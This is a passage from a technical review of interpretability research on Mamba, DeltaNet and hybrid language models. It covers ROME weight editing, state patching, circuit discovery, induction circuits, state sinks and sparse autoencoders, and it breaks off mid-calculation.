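$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}, \qquad C = KK^\top ,$$

where the columns of $K$ are keys that the matrix already handles. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output changes by $\Lambda\,(k_*^\top C^{-1}k)$, which is small for keys that have little in common with $k_*$.

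ROME's update is closely related to the delta rule. If $C$ is the identity matrix and $k_*$ has length one, the update becomes $W + (v_* - Wk_*)k_*^\top$, which is how DeltaNet overwrites a stored value when $\beta_t = 1$. ROME permanently changes the weights, whereas DeltaNet changes the state for the current text.

In transformers, ROME edits the second matrix of an MLP. Mamba has no MLP, so Sharma and colleagues tried three matrices in each layer:

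- $W_a$ supplies the input to the convolution and the SSM.
- $W_g$ supplies the output gate.
- $W_o$ is the output projection.

They used the first 2,000 cases in COUNTERFACT, a collection of false facts for testing edits. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. Generalisation applies the same test to paraphrases of the prompt, and specificity checks that the model has not switched to the new answer for facts about similar subjects. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a low result on any one lowers it.

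Edits to any of the three matrices scored well over a range of early to middle layers, but edits to $W_o$ had the best overall score and generalisation. Edits to $W_a$ generalised poorly in early layers. Edits to $W_g$ worked in many layers, but their efficacy and generalisation dropped suddenly at some middle layers. For both $W_g$ and $W_o$, the overall score and generalisation fell after about layer 43.

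Sharma and colleagues connect the success of editing $W_o$ with the strong early-site effect of the block output. A simpler explanation may be that an edit to $W_o$ adds the chosen value directly to the residual stream. Edits to $W_g$ and $W_a$ are less direct ways to produce a particular vector. An edit to $W_g$ first passes through a nonlinearity and a multiplication by the SSM output, and an edit to $W_a$ also passes through the convolution and the SSM.

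The efficacy measure is lenient because the new answer only has to score higher than the old one, not be the model's first choice. *ALOE* (2026) uses the stricter test of an exact match. After long series of edits to Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, ROME lost almost all its efficacy on COUNTERFACT. Sharma and colleagues do not report how Mamba responds to a long series of edits. An edit that changes the output may also be fragile. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) found that facts implanted by editing were much less stable under a second round of edits than facts from pretraining.

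### Does patching show where to edit?

ROME is one of several methods that first locate a fact and then edit the weights there. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes this as a mainstream approach to editing. The approach relies on the assumption that the best place to edit is where patching has the most effect. Hase and colleagues challenged that assumption in 2023 with experiments on transformers. Sharma and colleagues cite their work as showing that edits do not necessarily perform best at the locations patching identifies. Endy and colleagues draw a more favourable lesson from the same work, that early to intermediate layers are generally good places to insert facts and that one type of patching is informative about editing.

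In Mamba, patching gave some guidance about which layers to edit but was a poor guide to which matrix to edit. It suggested that information about the subject matters at the subject's last token until the middle-to-late layers, and edits did become less effective after about layer 43. The gate's effect was concentrated at the early site, like an MLP's, which suggested editing $W_g$, but editing $W_o$ worked better. Sharma and colleagues compared only average curves, so they did not test whether the best layer for patching a particular fact was also the best layer for editing it.

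Patching and editing can point to different locations for the same fact. Patching identifies activations that carry information, but the weights that produced the information may be elsewhere, an objection that *Weight Patching* raises against activation patching in general. Editing only requires a place where a new vector can override the old answer. The subject's vector passes through many layers before later tokens use it, so an edit in any of those layers could work, whichever layer originally supplied the fact.

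No comparable editing experiments on Mamba-2, RWKV-7 or hybrid models seem to have appeared since. Hybrids that use Gated DeltaNet have separate MLPs, so ROME could edit the same kind of matrix there as in a transformer. It is an open question whether such edits work as well when most of the attention layers are missing.

### Patching the state in hybrid models

A state patch replaces the model's whole memory, so Kale and colleagues patch from two donor prompts that differ in only one respect and compare the results. Their test prompts are lists of 17 facts followed by a question that takes two steps to answer. For example, a prompt might include the facts that the ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the garden, followed by the question of where the ball is.

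| | Test prompt | Control donor | Swapped donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's location | Garden | Garden | Kitchen |
| Bob's location | Kitchen | Kitchen | Garden |
| Carol's location | Hall | Hall | Hall |
| Question | Where is the ball? | Where is the cup? | Where is the cup? |

At the final token of the test prompt, they replaced the states of all the recurrent layers after the last attention layer. No later attention layer can supply these layers with information. If the recurrent layers look up Alice in their own states, the states from the swapped donor should raise the probability of "kitchen" relative to both "garden" and "hall". In both donor prompts the cup belongs to Carol, so an answer copied from either would be "hall".

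This happened in four of the seven hybrids. In the 8-billion-parameter Nemotron-H, the swap raised the odds of "kitchen" against "garden" in all 200 stories, by a factor of 2.7 on average. Swapping two locations that the question did not ask about multiplied the odds by only 1.06. When Kale and colleagues moved the facts to different rows of the list, the answer followed the person's name more than the row.

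The effect usually did not change the model's first choice, because the last attention layer had already put "garden" well ahead. Without that layer's update at the final token, the swap raised the share of stories in which Nemotron-H chose the donor's location by 22 percentage points. The other three models showed increases of 1.4 to 11 points.

Architecture alone does not explain which models show this effect. RecurrentGemma-9B showed none, which is unsurprising because its state is a vector with no keys to look up. But Nemotron-H-47B and Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2 also showed none, even though they have Mamba-2 layers. A 9-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA pruned and distilled from Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2 did show the effect. The effect in Nemotron-H also disappeared when the answers were room numbers instead of places.

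In a larger swap, Afendulev and colleagues combined the attention cache from one context with all the recurrent states from another. Each context had its own small dictionary and its own instruction about which language to answer in. When asked for a dictionary entry, the models gave the value from the context that supplied the attention cache, in the language set by the context that supplied the recurrent states. Both the value and the language followed this pattern in at least 99 per cent of cases in Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B, but in only 71 to 72 per cent in Falcon-H1-34B, where the language was less reliable.

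This is compatible with the finding that some recurrent layers can look up a location. Afendulev and colleagues scored the words the model produced, while Kale and colleagues measured changes in probability that were usually too small to alter the answer. The two groups also tested different models.

Recurrent layers may not always store associations in a form that a patch can transfer. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained models to read key-value pairs and then return the value for a given key. Transformers learned to store the associations within the context, while most of the state-space models seemed to compute them only at the last state, in a single layer. In these state-space models, a state patched in from an earlier token might carry the keys and values without the links between them.

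## Can circuits be found in recurrent models?

Researchers have found partial circuits in small Mamba models for two simple tasks: choosing the right name to complete a sentence, and continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. In both, Mamba's short convolution does part of the work that attention heads do in a transformer. The search methods needed little change, because they rely on the residual stream and not on attention. The circuits may not be unique, since in Mamba-2 two almost entirely different sets of heads both mattered for the same behaviour.

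### Scoring the connections between layers

Patching a layer's output shows whether the layer matters, but not which later layers use it. Circuit discovery therefore patches the connections between layers, called edges. Because the residual stream is a sum, an experimenter can replace what one earlier layer $i$ contributes to the input of layer $j$ and leave the other contributions alone:

$$\text{in}_j^{\text{patched}} = \text{in}_j - \text{out}_i + \text{out}_i^{*},$$

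where the star marks a value from the corrupted run. All the other layers still receive the original $\text{out}_i$.

ACDC (Conmy et al., 2023) works backwards from the model's output, patching one edge at a time and discarding the edge if the result hardly changes. This is slow because every edge needs its own forward pass. A 48-layer Mamba has 1,225 edges, counting the embedding and the final output as nodes. Treating each token of a 20-token prompt separately multiplies that number by 20.

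EAP instead estimates the effects of all the edges at once. For each edge, it multiplies the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input:

$$\text{attr}_{i\to j} = (\text{out}_i^{*} - \text{out}_i)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial\,\text{in}_j},$$

where $m$ is the measure of performance.

For example, suppose the sender outputs 2 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. The other layers contribute 1, so the receiver's input is 3, and patching the edge lowers it to 1. If $m$ is the square of this input, the patch lowers $m$ from 9 to 1, a true effect of −8. The gradient at the clean input is 6, so EAP estimates $-2 \times 6 = -12$. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso take the gradient from a run with every edge patched. That gradient is 2 here, so the estimate is −4.

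The integrated-gradients version of EAP reduces this error by averaging the gradient over several runs, usually 5 to 10, each applying a larger fraction of the patch than the last. With five runs, the receiver's input is 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5 and 1, and the average gradient is 4, which gives the correct effect of −8. The average is exact here because the gradient changes at a constant rate, which it generally does not do in a real network.

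### The indirect object task

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso applied these methods to the 370-million-parameter Mamba-1, using a task that other researchers had studied in GPT-2. In a typical prompt, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to an office, and the prompt ends with "Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to". The model should answer "Lucas", the only name that appears only once. The 370-million-parameter model was the smallest Mamba that did the task well, with about 96 per cent accuracy.

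They corrupted prompts by replacing one name wherever it occurred, or by changing which names the second sentence repeated, so that the answer changed. They then measured the gap between the scores of the original and corrupted answers, and rescaled it so that 1 means the model behaves as it does on the clean prompt and 0 means it behaves as it does on the corrupted one.

Layer 39 stood out in several experiments. Patching the input to one layer at one token had the largest effects at layers 0 and 39, and zeroing a whole layer's output did the most damage at the same two layers. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso also looked for the layers that move information between tokens. They blocked this movement in every layer by corrupting the inputs to the convolutions, then unblocked one layer at a time, always choosing the one that helped most, until accuracy reached about 90 per cent. They always restored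 layer 39 first. Layer 15 was also in every final set, but layer 0 was missing from 82 per cent of them, so layer 0 seems mostly to transform each token in place. The test is limited because it blocks only information that differs between the clean and corrupted prompts.

### How layer 39 handles names

Names enter layer 39's recurrent state one token late, so in "Lauren and Isaac gave", "Lauren" enters at "and" and "Isaac" enters at "gave". To test whether an earlier layer or layer 39's own convolution shifts the names, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso patched the convolution's slots separately. Each slot holds the weights for one relative position, such as the current token or the previous one. The strongest effect came from patching the slot for the previous token at the token after the name, so layer 39's convolution shifts the names.

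They then tested whether they could change the answer by editing these shifted names. For each name and each of the five places where a name occurs in the prompt, they averaged 50 to 100 examples of the vector that enters the SSM. They subtracted the average for the current name and added the average for another name. The new name then scored higher than the original more than 95 per cent of the time. This is a fairly lenient measure of success, because it compares only those two names. Replacing the vector with the other name's average also worked, but less well. The success of the subtraction suggests that layer 39 represents names as directions that can be added and removed.

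The averages for the first three places were interchangeable, but those for the fourth and fifth places, where a name occurs for the second time, were much less compatible with them. The SSM's input therefore seems to differ between repeated and new names. Layer 39's convolution cannot produce this difference by itself. It has four slots, but the slot for the token three positions back is always zero, probably because of a bug in Mamba's training code, according to Ensign and Garriga-Alonso. The convolution therefore uses only two earlier tokens, too few to detect that the fifth name appeared in the previous sentence. Some earlier layer must have compared the names. Layer 15 is an obvious candidate, but nobody has shown how it contributes.

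Patching the recurrent state showed that layer 39 keeps the names until the final token, and patching the layer's output showed that only its output at the final token matters for the answer.

### The circuit from EAP and ACDC

Standard EAP sums an edge's scores over all tokens. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso introduced a positional version that keeps a separate score for each token, so it can distinguish an edge that carries the first name from one that carries the fourth. Separate scores also prevent a positive score at one token from cancelling a negative score at another. The method only works if the prompts have the same layout.

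They ranked the edges by score and used a binary search to find the smallest number of top-ranked edges that gave at least 85 per cent accuracy. The positional circuit included some edges from layer 39 at tokens other than the last. Removing them all lowered accuracy only from 85.2 to 83.8 per cent, which supports the earlier finding that only the final token's output matters.

Another run started with the circuit from non-positional EAP and used ACDC to prune it further, this time including edges inside each layer, such as the separate convolution slots. The resulting circuit was 88 per cent accurate on held-out prompts. Accuracy rose slightly because most of the edges that ACDC removed had been making the model worse at the task. ACDC again found the one-token shift in layer 39.

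Despite these scores, the circuit is much harder to interpret. EAP and ACDC identify which edges to keep, but people still have to work out what those edges do. In the positional version, most layers up to layer 40 receive most of the names directly from the embedding or layer 0. Layers 1, 3, 5 and 9 pass information only to layer 39, but layers 28, 31 to 34 and 40 have more complicated connections that Ensign and Garriga-Alonso did not fully explain. They also did not explain how later layers turn layer 39's output into a name.

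### Induction in one Mamba layer

Induction is a simpler task. If a text contains token A followed by token B, and A appears again later, the model predicts B. Transformers usually do this with two attention heads in different layers. A previous-token head copies information about A to B's position. At the second A, an induction head uses that information to attend to B and copies it.

In *Towards Universality*, a paper mainly about comparing features across architectures, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) looked for the equivalent circuit in a 24-layer Mamba-1 with 130 million parameters. They used path patching, which replaces a value with its corrupted version, lets the change spread only along chosen routes and holds everything else at its clean value. Their inputs were random sequences in which the two A's were 8 to 128 tokens apart. The table shows how much each patch changed the model's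 score for B.

| Patched value | Change in the score for B |
|---|---|
| Layer 17 state, just before the second A | −8.1 to −10.2 |
| Layer 20 state, just before the second A | −0.7 to −2.0 |
| Layer 17 SSM input, at B | About 0 |
| Layer 17 SSM input, one token after B | −9.1 to −16.8 |
| Layer 17 convolution input at B, with B corrupted | −9.1 to −15.2 |
| Layer 17 convolution input at A, with A corrupted | −8.3 to −11.4 |

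Layer 17 therefore performs most of the computation. At the token after B, its convolution combines A and B, and the SSM writes the result into the state. When A appears again, the model uses it to retrieve B from the state. Wang and colleagues describe the other layers as mostly irrelevant, but patching layer 12 changed the score by about −2 at the two longest distances, more than patching layer 20 did.

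Mamba's update rule helps explain the role of the convolution. Mamba-1 computes the key and value of each write from the same vector, so one write can link token A with token B only if that vector contains information about both. The convolution can combine this information within the layer, whereas a transformer needs an attention head in an earlier layer to do so.

This does not explain the delay. The convolution already covers both A and B at B's position, so the layer could write the pair there. Wang and colleagues found the same delay in their Mamba on the indirect object task, which is good evidence that it is not peculiar to the larger model that Ensign and Garriga-Alonso studied. Neither group knows what purpose the delay serves.

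Wang and colleagues conclude that Mamba and transformers implement the same induction algorithm. The two circuits have the same broad steps, but this conclusion is a qualitative judgement, and the researchers did not measure how similar the circuits are.

### Associative recall across architectures

Arora and colleagues trained small models of seven architectures from scratch on the key-value task, which is called associative recall. Each prompt contained 32 key-value pairs. One of the architectures, Based, alternates short convolutions with linear attention (attention without the softmax).

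They corrupted the relevant key where it first appeared, then restored the clean vector entering the second layer at one token. If restoring the vector at the value brings back the right answer, the first layer has moved information about the key to the value, as in transformer induction. If restoring it works only at the final token, the first layer has already retrieved the answer there. The table gives the average probability of the correct answer, in per cent, for the widest models.

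| Architecture | No corruption | Key corrupted | Restored at the value | Restored at the final token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100.0 | 4.8 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 29.9 |

(Hyena is an older design built from long convolutions. The two remaining architectures, H3 and BaseConv, barely learned the task.)

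The transformers and Based clearly use induction, while Mamba, DeltaNet and Hyena seem to link the key with its value only at the final token. But these patches replace vectors between layers, so they cannot show what happens inside a layer. When Arora and colleagues patched the output of Mamba's convolution, they found that the convolution had moved the key's information well before the final token. In nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task to some extent, the first layer's convolution moved this information to the next key in the list, which is the token after the value. Wang and colleagues found the same delay in a pretrained Mamba.

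Arora and colleagues therefore count Mamba's method as a form of induction. The convolution makes the association and the SSM retrieves it, both within one layer. Mamba failed to learn the task when they removed the convolution or shortened it to cover only the current token. They did not examine DeltaNet's layers in the same way, so it is unclear whether DeltaNet works like this.

The same recurrence can support two different circuits, and which one a model learns depends on the task and on whether a convolution is available. In a second task, a key and its value could be several tokens apart, as in "John had some chicken", where the model should answer a question about the chicken with "John". Mamba learned this task even without a convolution, giving the correct answer an average probability of 93.4 per cent. Restoring the vector at the value now recovered most of the performance, so the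 model had learned two-layer induction like a transformer's.

These are small models trained on a single artificial task. Wang and colleagues' results on a pretrained Mamba suggest that the one-layer circuit also develops when a model is trained on ordinary text, but there is no similar check for the two-layer version.

### The state sink in Mamba-2

Many transformer heads put much of their attention on the first token, an effect called the attention sink. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports a similar effect in Falcon-Mamba-7B. In a sample of 200 channels per layer, the first token had the highest average weight in the implicit attention matrix, and its weight grew with depth. However, a large weight does not show that the model needs the token. Endy and colleagues found that blocking the first token's connection to the final token had little effect on factual recall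 in the same model.

Jiang (2026), in *Detection vs. Execution*, studied a related effect, the state sink. In Mamba models, the step size $\Delta_t$, which sets both write strength and decay, is unusually large at the beginning-of-text marker and at newlines. To find which Mamba-2 heads are responsible, Jiang used a simple probe that counted a head as active on a type of token if its average step size before the softplus was at least 0.5 higher there than on ordinary tokens.

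- Start specialists are active only on the marker that begins the text. They make up 5.0 per cent of the heads in the 2.7-billion-parameter model.
- Dual heads are active on exactly two types of token, such as the start marker and newlines. They make up 35.4 per cent.

Jiang switched off each set of heads by zeroing its gates, then measured the model's loss on the first few tokens of a text and on newlines. The table shows how much more the loss rose than when Jiang switched off the same number of random heads. The units are nats, and a rise of one nat means the correct token became about 2.7 times less likely. Each cell gives the results for Wikipedia text and for the Pile.

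| Heads switched off | Prediction | Mamba-2 1.3B | Mamba-2 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start specialists | First tokens of a text | 1.12 / 1.11 | 1.84 / 2.26 |
| Dual heads | First tokens of a text | −0.40 / −0.14 | 1.14 / 1.00 |
| Start specialists | Newlines | 3.11 / 0.75 | 7.42 / 1.57 |
| Dual heads | Newlines | −1.08 / −0.21 | −5.79 / 0.53 |

The start specialists mattered for newlines, although the probe had not detected activity in them there. The dual heads often mattered less than random heads, which makes the difference negative. Jiang concludes that the dual heads detect boundaries while the start specialists act on them.

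This division of labour is not clear-cut. In the larger model, the dual heads also mattered for the first tokens of a text, and their effect on newlines had opposite signs in the two text collections. The choice of random heads affected the result, because the random sets for the dual heads could include start specialists. When Jiang excluded these, the dual heads' newline effect on Wikipedia text changed from −1.08 to 0.11 in the smaller model but stayed strongly negative in the larger one.

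The start specialists also mattered for retrieval. The 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 always found a hidden item in 1,024 tokens of text, but never found it with these heads switched off. It still found the item every time when the same number of random heads, or of other heads with similarly large step sizes, were switched off instead. In a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba-1, switching off start-specialist channels had the same effect, but so did switching off other channels with large step sizes. The Mamba-1 result therefore does not show that the specialists have a special role.

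### One behaviour, different sets of heads

A revised version of the paper, *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, tests more directly whether the probe had found the right heads. It compares the start specialists with the same number of heads from the top of a ranking. The two sets shared only 11 of 251 heads in the 1.3-billion-parameter model and 13 of 254 in the 2.7-billion-parameter model. Switching off either set made newline predictions much worse. In the smaller model, the effect was 3.92 nats for the start specialists and 8.50 for the top-ranked heads. In the larger model, the effects were almost identical, at 7.50 and 7.49. A researcher using only one of these methods could have reported a convincing circuit and missed nearly all the heads in the other set.

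Jiang registered the main predictions before running the experiments, and several failed. One was that at least three of four other measures of the sink would substantially agree with the probe about which heads or channels were involved. This required an overlap (shared units divided by all units in either set) above 0.4, but the overlaps were only 0.07 to 0.15 across seven Mamba models. Another prediction was that units whose state survives longest would be the least likely to have very large step sizes. The expected correlation appeared in the two larger Mamba-2 models but not in the smallest one or in any of the four Mamba-1 models. Jiang also predicted that step sizes would fall into two distinct groups, and they did. The comparison of the two nearly separate sets was added during revision and not registered in advance, so it needs independent replication more than the registered results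 do.

If removing either of two separate sets damages a behaviour, neither set is the whole circuit. They could be successive steps of one computation. If they were redundant circuits, each could produce the behaviour alone, so removing one would do little harm. Jiang did not test whether either set was sufficient by itself, so the experiments show that both contribute but not how they work together.

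EAP has the opposite weakness. It found a nearly sufficient set of edges for the indirect object task, but other sets might be sufficient too. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso could remove about half of Mamba's layers, one after another, with little loss of accuracy, and the same was true of GPT-2 Small. The set of layers that had to move information between tokens also varied with the prompt template and the corruption. The problem is therefore not specific to recurrent models, although Mamba-2 is an unusually clear example.

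A circuit in a recurrent model can also vary in which parts of the state it uses. The numbers in a Mamba-1 channel's state decay independently, so each one's contribution to the channel's output can be calculated exactly. Bhattacharya (2026), in *An Exact Instrument for State Usage in Selective State-Space Models*, calculated these contributions in models with up to 7 billion parameters and found that the important numbers change with the text. In the layers where they changed most, choosing which numbers to keep for each passage roughly halved the error compared with keeping the same numbers for every passage. A circuit that names particular numbers in the state may therefore hold only for texts like those used to find it, even if its layers and heads stay the same.

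## Do sparse autoencoders work on recurrent models?

Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the residual stream of a recurrent model just as they would on a transformer, and the features they find in small Mamba models resemble those in transformers. Training an SAE on the recurrent state is harder because the state is a matrix that accumulates writes from many tokens. The main attempt to build an SAE for these writes comes from a single-author preprint. The SAE's dictionary entries can partly replace the model's own writes in one small hybrid and in a small Mamba-2, but not in a larger hybrid or in two other recurrent models.

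### The SAE objective

An SAE's encoder computes a coefficient for each dictionary entry, and its decoder adds up the entries in those proportions:

$$f(x)=\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i .$$

Here $d_i$ is the $i$-th entry, a vector of the same length as $x$. Training minimises

$$\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x).$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors and the second pushes most coefficients to zero. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer coefficients active but makes the reconstruction worse. A variant called TopK drops the second term and keeps the $k$ largest coefficients. Researchers hope that each active coefficient stands for something a person can recognise.

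*Qwen-Scope* (2026) uses the same procedure to train TopK SAEs on the residual streams of the Qwen3 transformers and the hybrid Qwen3.5. Almost all of these SAEs ended training with a negligible number of dead entries (entries that never activate).

### Do Mamba and transformers learn the same features?

Besides tracing Mamba's induction circuit, Wang and colleagues compared the features of the 130-million-parameter Mamba with those of Pythia-160M, a transformer trained on the same text. They trained an SAE with 24,576 entries on the residual stream after each of Mamba's 24 layers and each of Pythia's 12. They then ran both models on the same million tokens. For each Pythia feature, they searched all of Mamba's layers for the feature whose activations correlated best with it:

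$$\rho_i=\max_j\ \text{corr}\big(f_i^{\text{Pythia}},\,f_j^{\text{Mamba}}\big).$$

The highest correlation among so many candidates will be fairly high even by chance. For comparison, Wang and colleagues repeated the search with a random SAE, a second SAE trained on the same Pythia, and a separately trained Pythia. The table gives the average best correlation.

| Where the match comes from | Small models | 2.8-billion-parameter models | Small models, TopK SAEs |
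|---|---|---|---|
| A second SAE on the same Pythia | 0.806 | 0.878 | 0.726 |
| Another training run of Pythia | 0.725 | 0.847 | 0.680 |
| Mamba | 0.681 | 0.792 | 0.643 |

For the small models, the random SAE would have an average correlation above 0.196 less than 1 per cent of the time. Retraining the SAE lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.806, and retraining the model lowers it to 0.725. Changing the architecture lowers it by only another 0.044, to 0.681. That last drop may slightly understate the effect of architecture, because Mamba's 24 layers provide twice as many candidate features as the retrained Pythia's 12.

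Individual neurons matched much less closely, with an average best correlation of 0.291. Matching features tended to lie at the same relative depth, so a feature in Pythia's layer 5 usually had its counterpart around Mamba's layer 10.

The average correlation depends partly on how simple the features are. More than a quarter of Pythia's features had a match with a correlation above 0.95, but these mostly respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark. Features for broader themes had lower correlations, in part because two features can share a theme and still respond most strongly to different examples. Features whose best match was below about 0.2 were mostly uninterpretable. For these reasons, Wang and colleagues could not identify any feature unique to one architecture.

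The evidence for RWKV is weaker. Matching Pythia's features to those of a 169-million-parameter RWKV gave an average correlation of 0.61, but matching RWKV's features to Pythia's gave only 0.49. Without a second training run of RWKV for comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from the architecture. In all these comparisons, a high correlation shows that two features respond to the same text, but not whether the two models use them in the same way.

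### A comparison with unequal dictionaries

A later study makes a stronger claim on weaker evidence. Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared Mamba-130m with Pythia-70m on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia, using one SAE from the middle of each model. They recorded only whether a feature was active on each token, and measured overlap with the Jaccard score:

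$$J=\frac{\text{tokens on which both features are active}}{\text{tokens on which at least one is active}} .$$

They report that 99.98 per cent of Mamba's features align strongly with a Pythia feature. But they chose the threshold for strong alignment, 0.35, after seeing the scores. The highest score was only 0.412, which means that even the best-matched pair of features was active together on only 41 per cent of the tokens that activated either one.

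All but 3 of the 12,288 best scores fell between 0.35 and 0.412, a strangely narrow range given how widely the correlations varied in Wang and colleagues' study. One possible explanation is that many features were active on a large share of tokens, since even the weakest activation counted. Two unrelated features each active on 55 per cent of tokens would have a Jaccard score of about 0.38 by chance. Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that they had no random baseline, which could have ruled out this explanation.

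The dictionaries also differed in size, with 12,288 entries for Mamba and 32,768 for Pythia. The larger Pythia dictionary contains more possible matches for each Mamba feature, which inflates the scores. The smaller Mamba dictionary may also force unrelated concepts to share an entry.

Nagaraj and colleagues hypothesize that Mamba's fixed-size state forces it to combine unrelated formatting details. One Mamba feature responded to slashes in web addresses, the hyphen in "K-12" and capitalised letters in a Spanish film title, while its closest Pythia counterpart responded only to line breaks after times in tables. However, a smaller dictionary could produce the same pattern in any model, and the SAE was applied to the residual stream, not the state. Training SAEs of equal size on both models would help test whether dictionary size explains the difference.

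### Transcoders for Mamba blocks

An SAE describes the vector at one point in the model but not how a layer turns its input into its output. A transcoder has a similar structure, but it is trained to predict a layer's output from the layer's input using a few active features. This lets researchers trace connections from features in one layer to features in the next.

In a transformer, the usual target is the MLP. Mamba has no separate MLP, so *Mambacoders find interpretable Mamba feature circuits*, a blog post, trains a transcoder to imitate the whole Mamba block:

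$$\text{MambaCoder}_\ell(x_t)=W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x_t+b_{\text{enc}})+b_{\text{dec}}\approx\text{MambaBlock}_\ell(x_t).$$

Unlike an MLP's output, the Mamba block's output depends on its recurrent state as well as on the current token. The MambaCoder receives only the current token's residual vector, so it can't reproduce anything the block retrieves from earlier tokens unless that vector already predicts it. The post treats this problem as minor, on the grounds that most information moves between tokens before the last layer, but gives no figures for how closely the MambaCoders match the blocks.

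Tracing a circuit requires two kinds of connection. The first runs from feature $j$ in one layer to feature $i$ in a later layer at the same token. Its strength is the activation of $j$ times the dot product of $j$'s decoder vector and $i$'s encoder vector $e_i$. The second runs from an earlier token $s$ to feature $i$ at token $t$, through channel $c$ of the SSM, and uses the implicit attention matrix:

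$$\text{attr}=M^{(c)}_{t,s}\;x^{(c)}_s\;(W_o^\top e_i)_c ,$$

where $x^{(c)}_s$ is the channel's input at token $s$ and $W_o$ is the block's output projection. (The post's formula leaves out $W_o$, although the SSM channels and the residual stream have different widths.) The method treats the convolution and the output gate as simple rescalings of each channel. That is reasonable for the gate, which acts on each token separately, but the convolution moves information between neighbouring tokens and does essential work in Mamba's induction circuits.

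The post demonstrates the method on a four-layer Mamba trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Given "I'm so", the model predicts words such as "excited". Given "I like to eat toasts for breakfast. I'm so", it predicts "hungry", and feature 3498 in layer 1 activates strongly on the last token. Switching this feature on for the short prompt changed the top prediction from "excited" to "hungry". When the model continued "Once upon a time" with the feature switched on, all four example stories turned to food or kitchens.

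The tracing algorithm links the feature to channel 920 in layer 0, which carries information from the word "eat" to the final token. The post describes the circuit as causally verified, but its interventions tested only the feature's effect on the output. The evidence for the route from "eat" comes from the approximate attribution formula. Switching off channel 920, or blocking it at "eat", would show whether the feature depends on the channel.

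### Why an ordinary SAE does not fit the state

*WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) studied the Gated DeltaNet layers of the hybrid model Qwen3.5-0.8B, where each head's state is a 128 by 128 matrix. An ordinary SAE can flatten this matrix into a vector of 16,384 numbers and learn to reconstruct it, but testing what a dictionary entry does is difficult. The natural test is to replace one token's write to the state with the entry and see whether the model continues as before.

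A write $kv^\top$ has rank 1, and reading it with a query $q$ gives $(k^\top q)\,v$, so the query only scales $v$. An entry from a flattened SAE usually has a higher rank once it is reshaped into a matrix. For instance, the two-by-two identity matrix returns $(1,0)$ for the query $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ for the query $(0,1)$, which no single write can do. In a 128-by-128 state, one entry can be equivalent to 128 writes added together. An experimenter can still add such an entry to the state, but it is not a substitute for what one token wrote.

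WriteSAE avoids this by requiring every entry to be an outer product. Young's notation is inconsistent about the order of the two factors. The paper writes entries as $v_iw_i^\top$ and compares them with $k_tv_t^\top$, which puts $v_i$ in the key's place, but its formula for an entry's effect multiplies $w_i$ by the query. To avoid confusion, let each entry be $\kappa_i\nu_i^\top$, where the key factor $\kappa_i$ meets the query and the value factor $\nu_i$ sets the direction of the output. The training objective is then to minimise

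$$\Big\|(S_t-\bar S)-\sum_{i\in\text{TopK}}a_i\,\kappa_i\nu_i^\top\Big\|^2 ,$$

where $\bar S$ is the average state and $a_i$ is the entry's coefficient, plus a term that revives dead entries.

A rank-1 dictionary entry needs only 256 numbers instead of 16,384. Forcing entries to have rank 1 raised the reconstruction error by at most 8 per cent in layers 1 and 9, but by 75 per cent in layer 17. The SAE also learns to reconstruct the whole state, which contains the decayed writes of many tokens, while the test replaces the write of just one token. A dictionary could therefore reconstruct the state well but still be bad at replacing a single write.

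### Predicting an entry's effect on the output

Suppose an experimenter adds $\varepsilon\,\kappa_i\nu_i^\top$ to the state at token $s$. In Gated DeltaNet, the later tokens' own writes are the same with and without this addition, because the layer computes its keys, values and gates from the layers below. They cancel when one trajectory is subtracted from the other, so the difference between the two states evolves as

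$$\delta S_r=\alpha_r\,(I-\beta_r k_rk_r^\top)\,\delta S_{r-1}.$$

If $\kappa_i$ is nearly orthogonal to the later keys, the erasing term does little and only the forget gates matter:

$$\delta S_t\approx\varepsilon\,G\,\kappa_i\nu_i^\top,\qquad G=\prod_{r=s+1}^{t}\alpha_r .$$

Reading this with the query gives a change of $\varepsilon\,G\,(\kappa_i^\top q_t)\,\nu_i$ in the head's output. The head's output projection $W_O$ then maps it into the residual stream, where its dot product with the output vector $u_{\text{tok}}$ of a token gives the change in that token's score:

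$$\Delta\ell_{\text{tok}}\approx\varepsilon\;G\;(\kappa_i^\top q_t)\;(u_{\text{tok}}^\top W_O\,\nu_i).$$

Young omits $W_O$ from the main formula but includes it later when choosing directions for steering. The formula needs $W_O$ to make the vector lengths match, since $\nu_i$ has 128 entries and $u_{\text{tok}}$ has as many as the residual stream.

As an example, let $\varepsilon=2$, and suppose the forget gates at the next two tokens are 0.9 and 0.8, so $G=0.72$. If $\kappa_i^\top q_t=0.5$ and $u_{\text{tok}}^\top W_O\nu_i=1.5$, the token's score rises by

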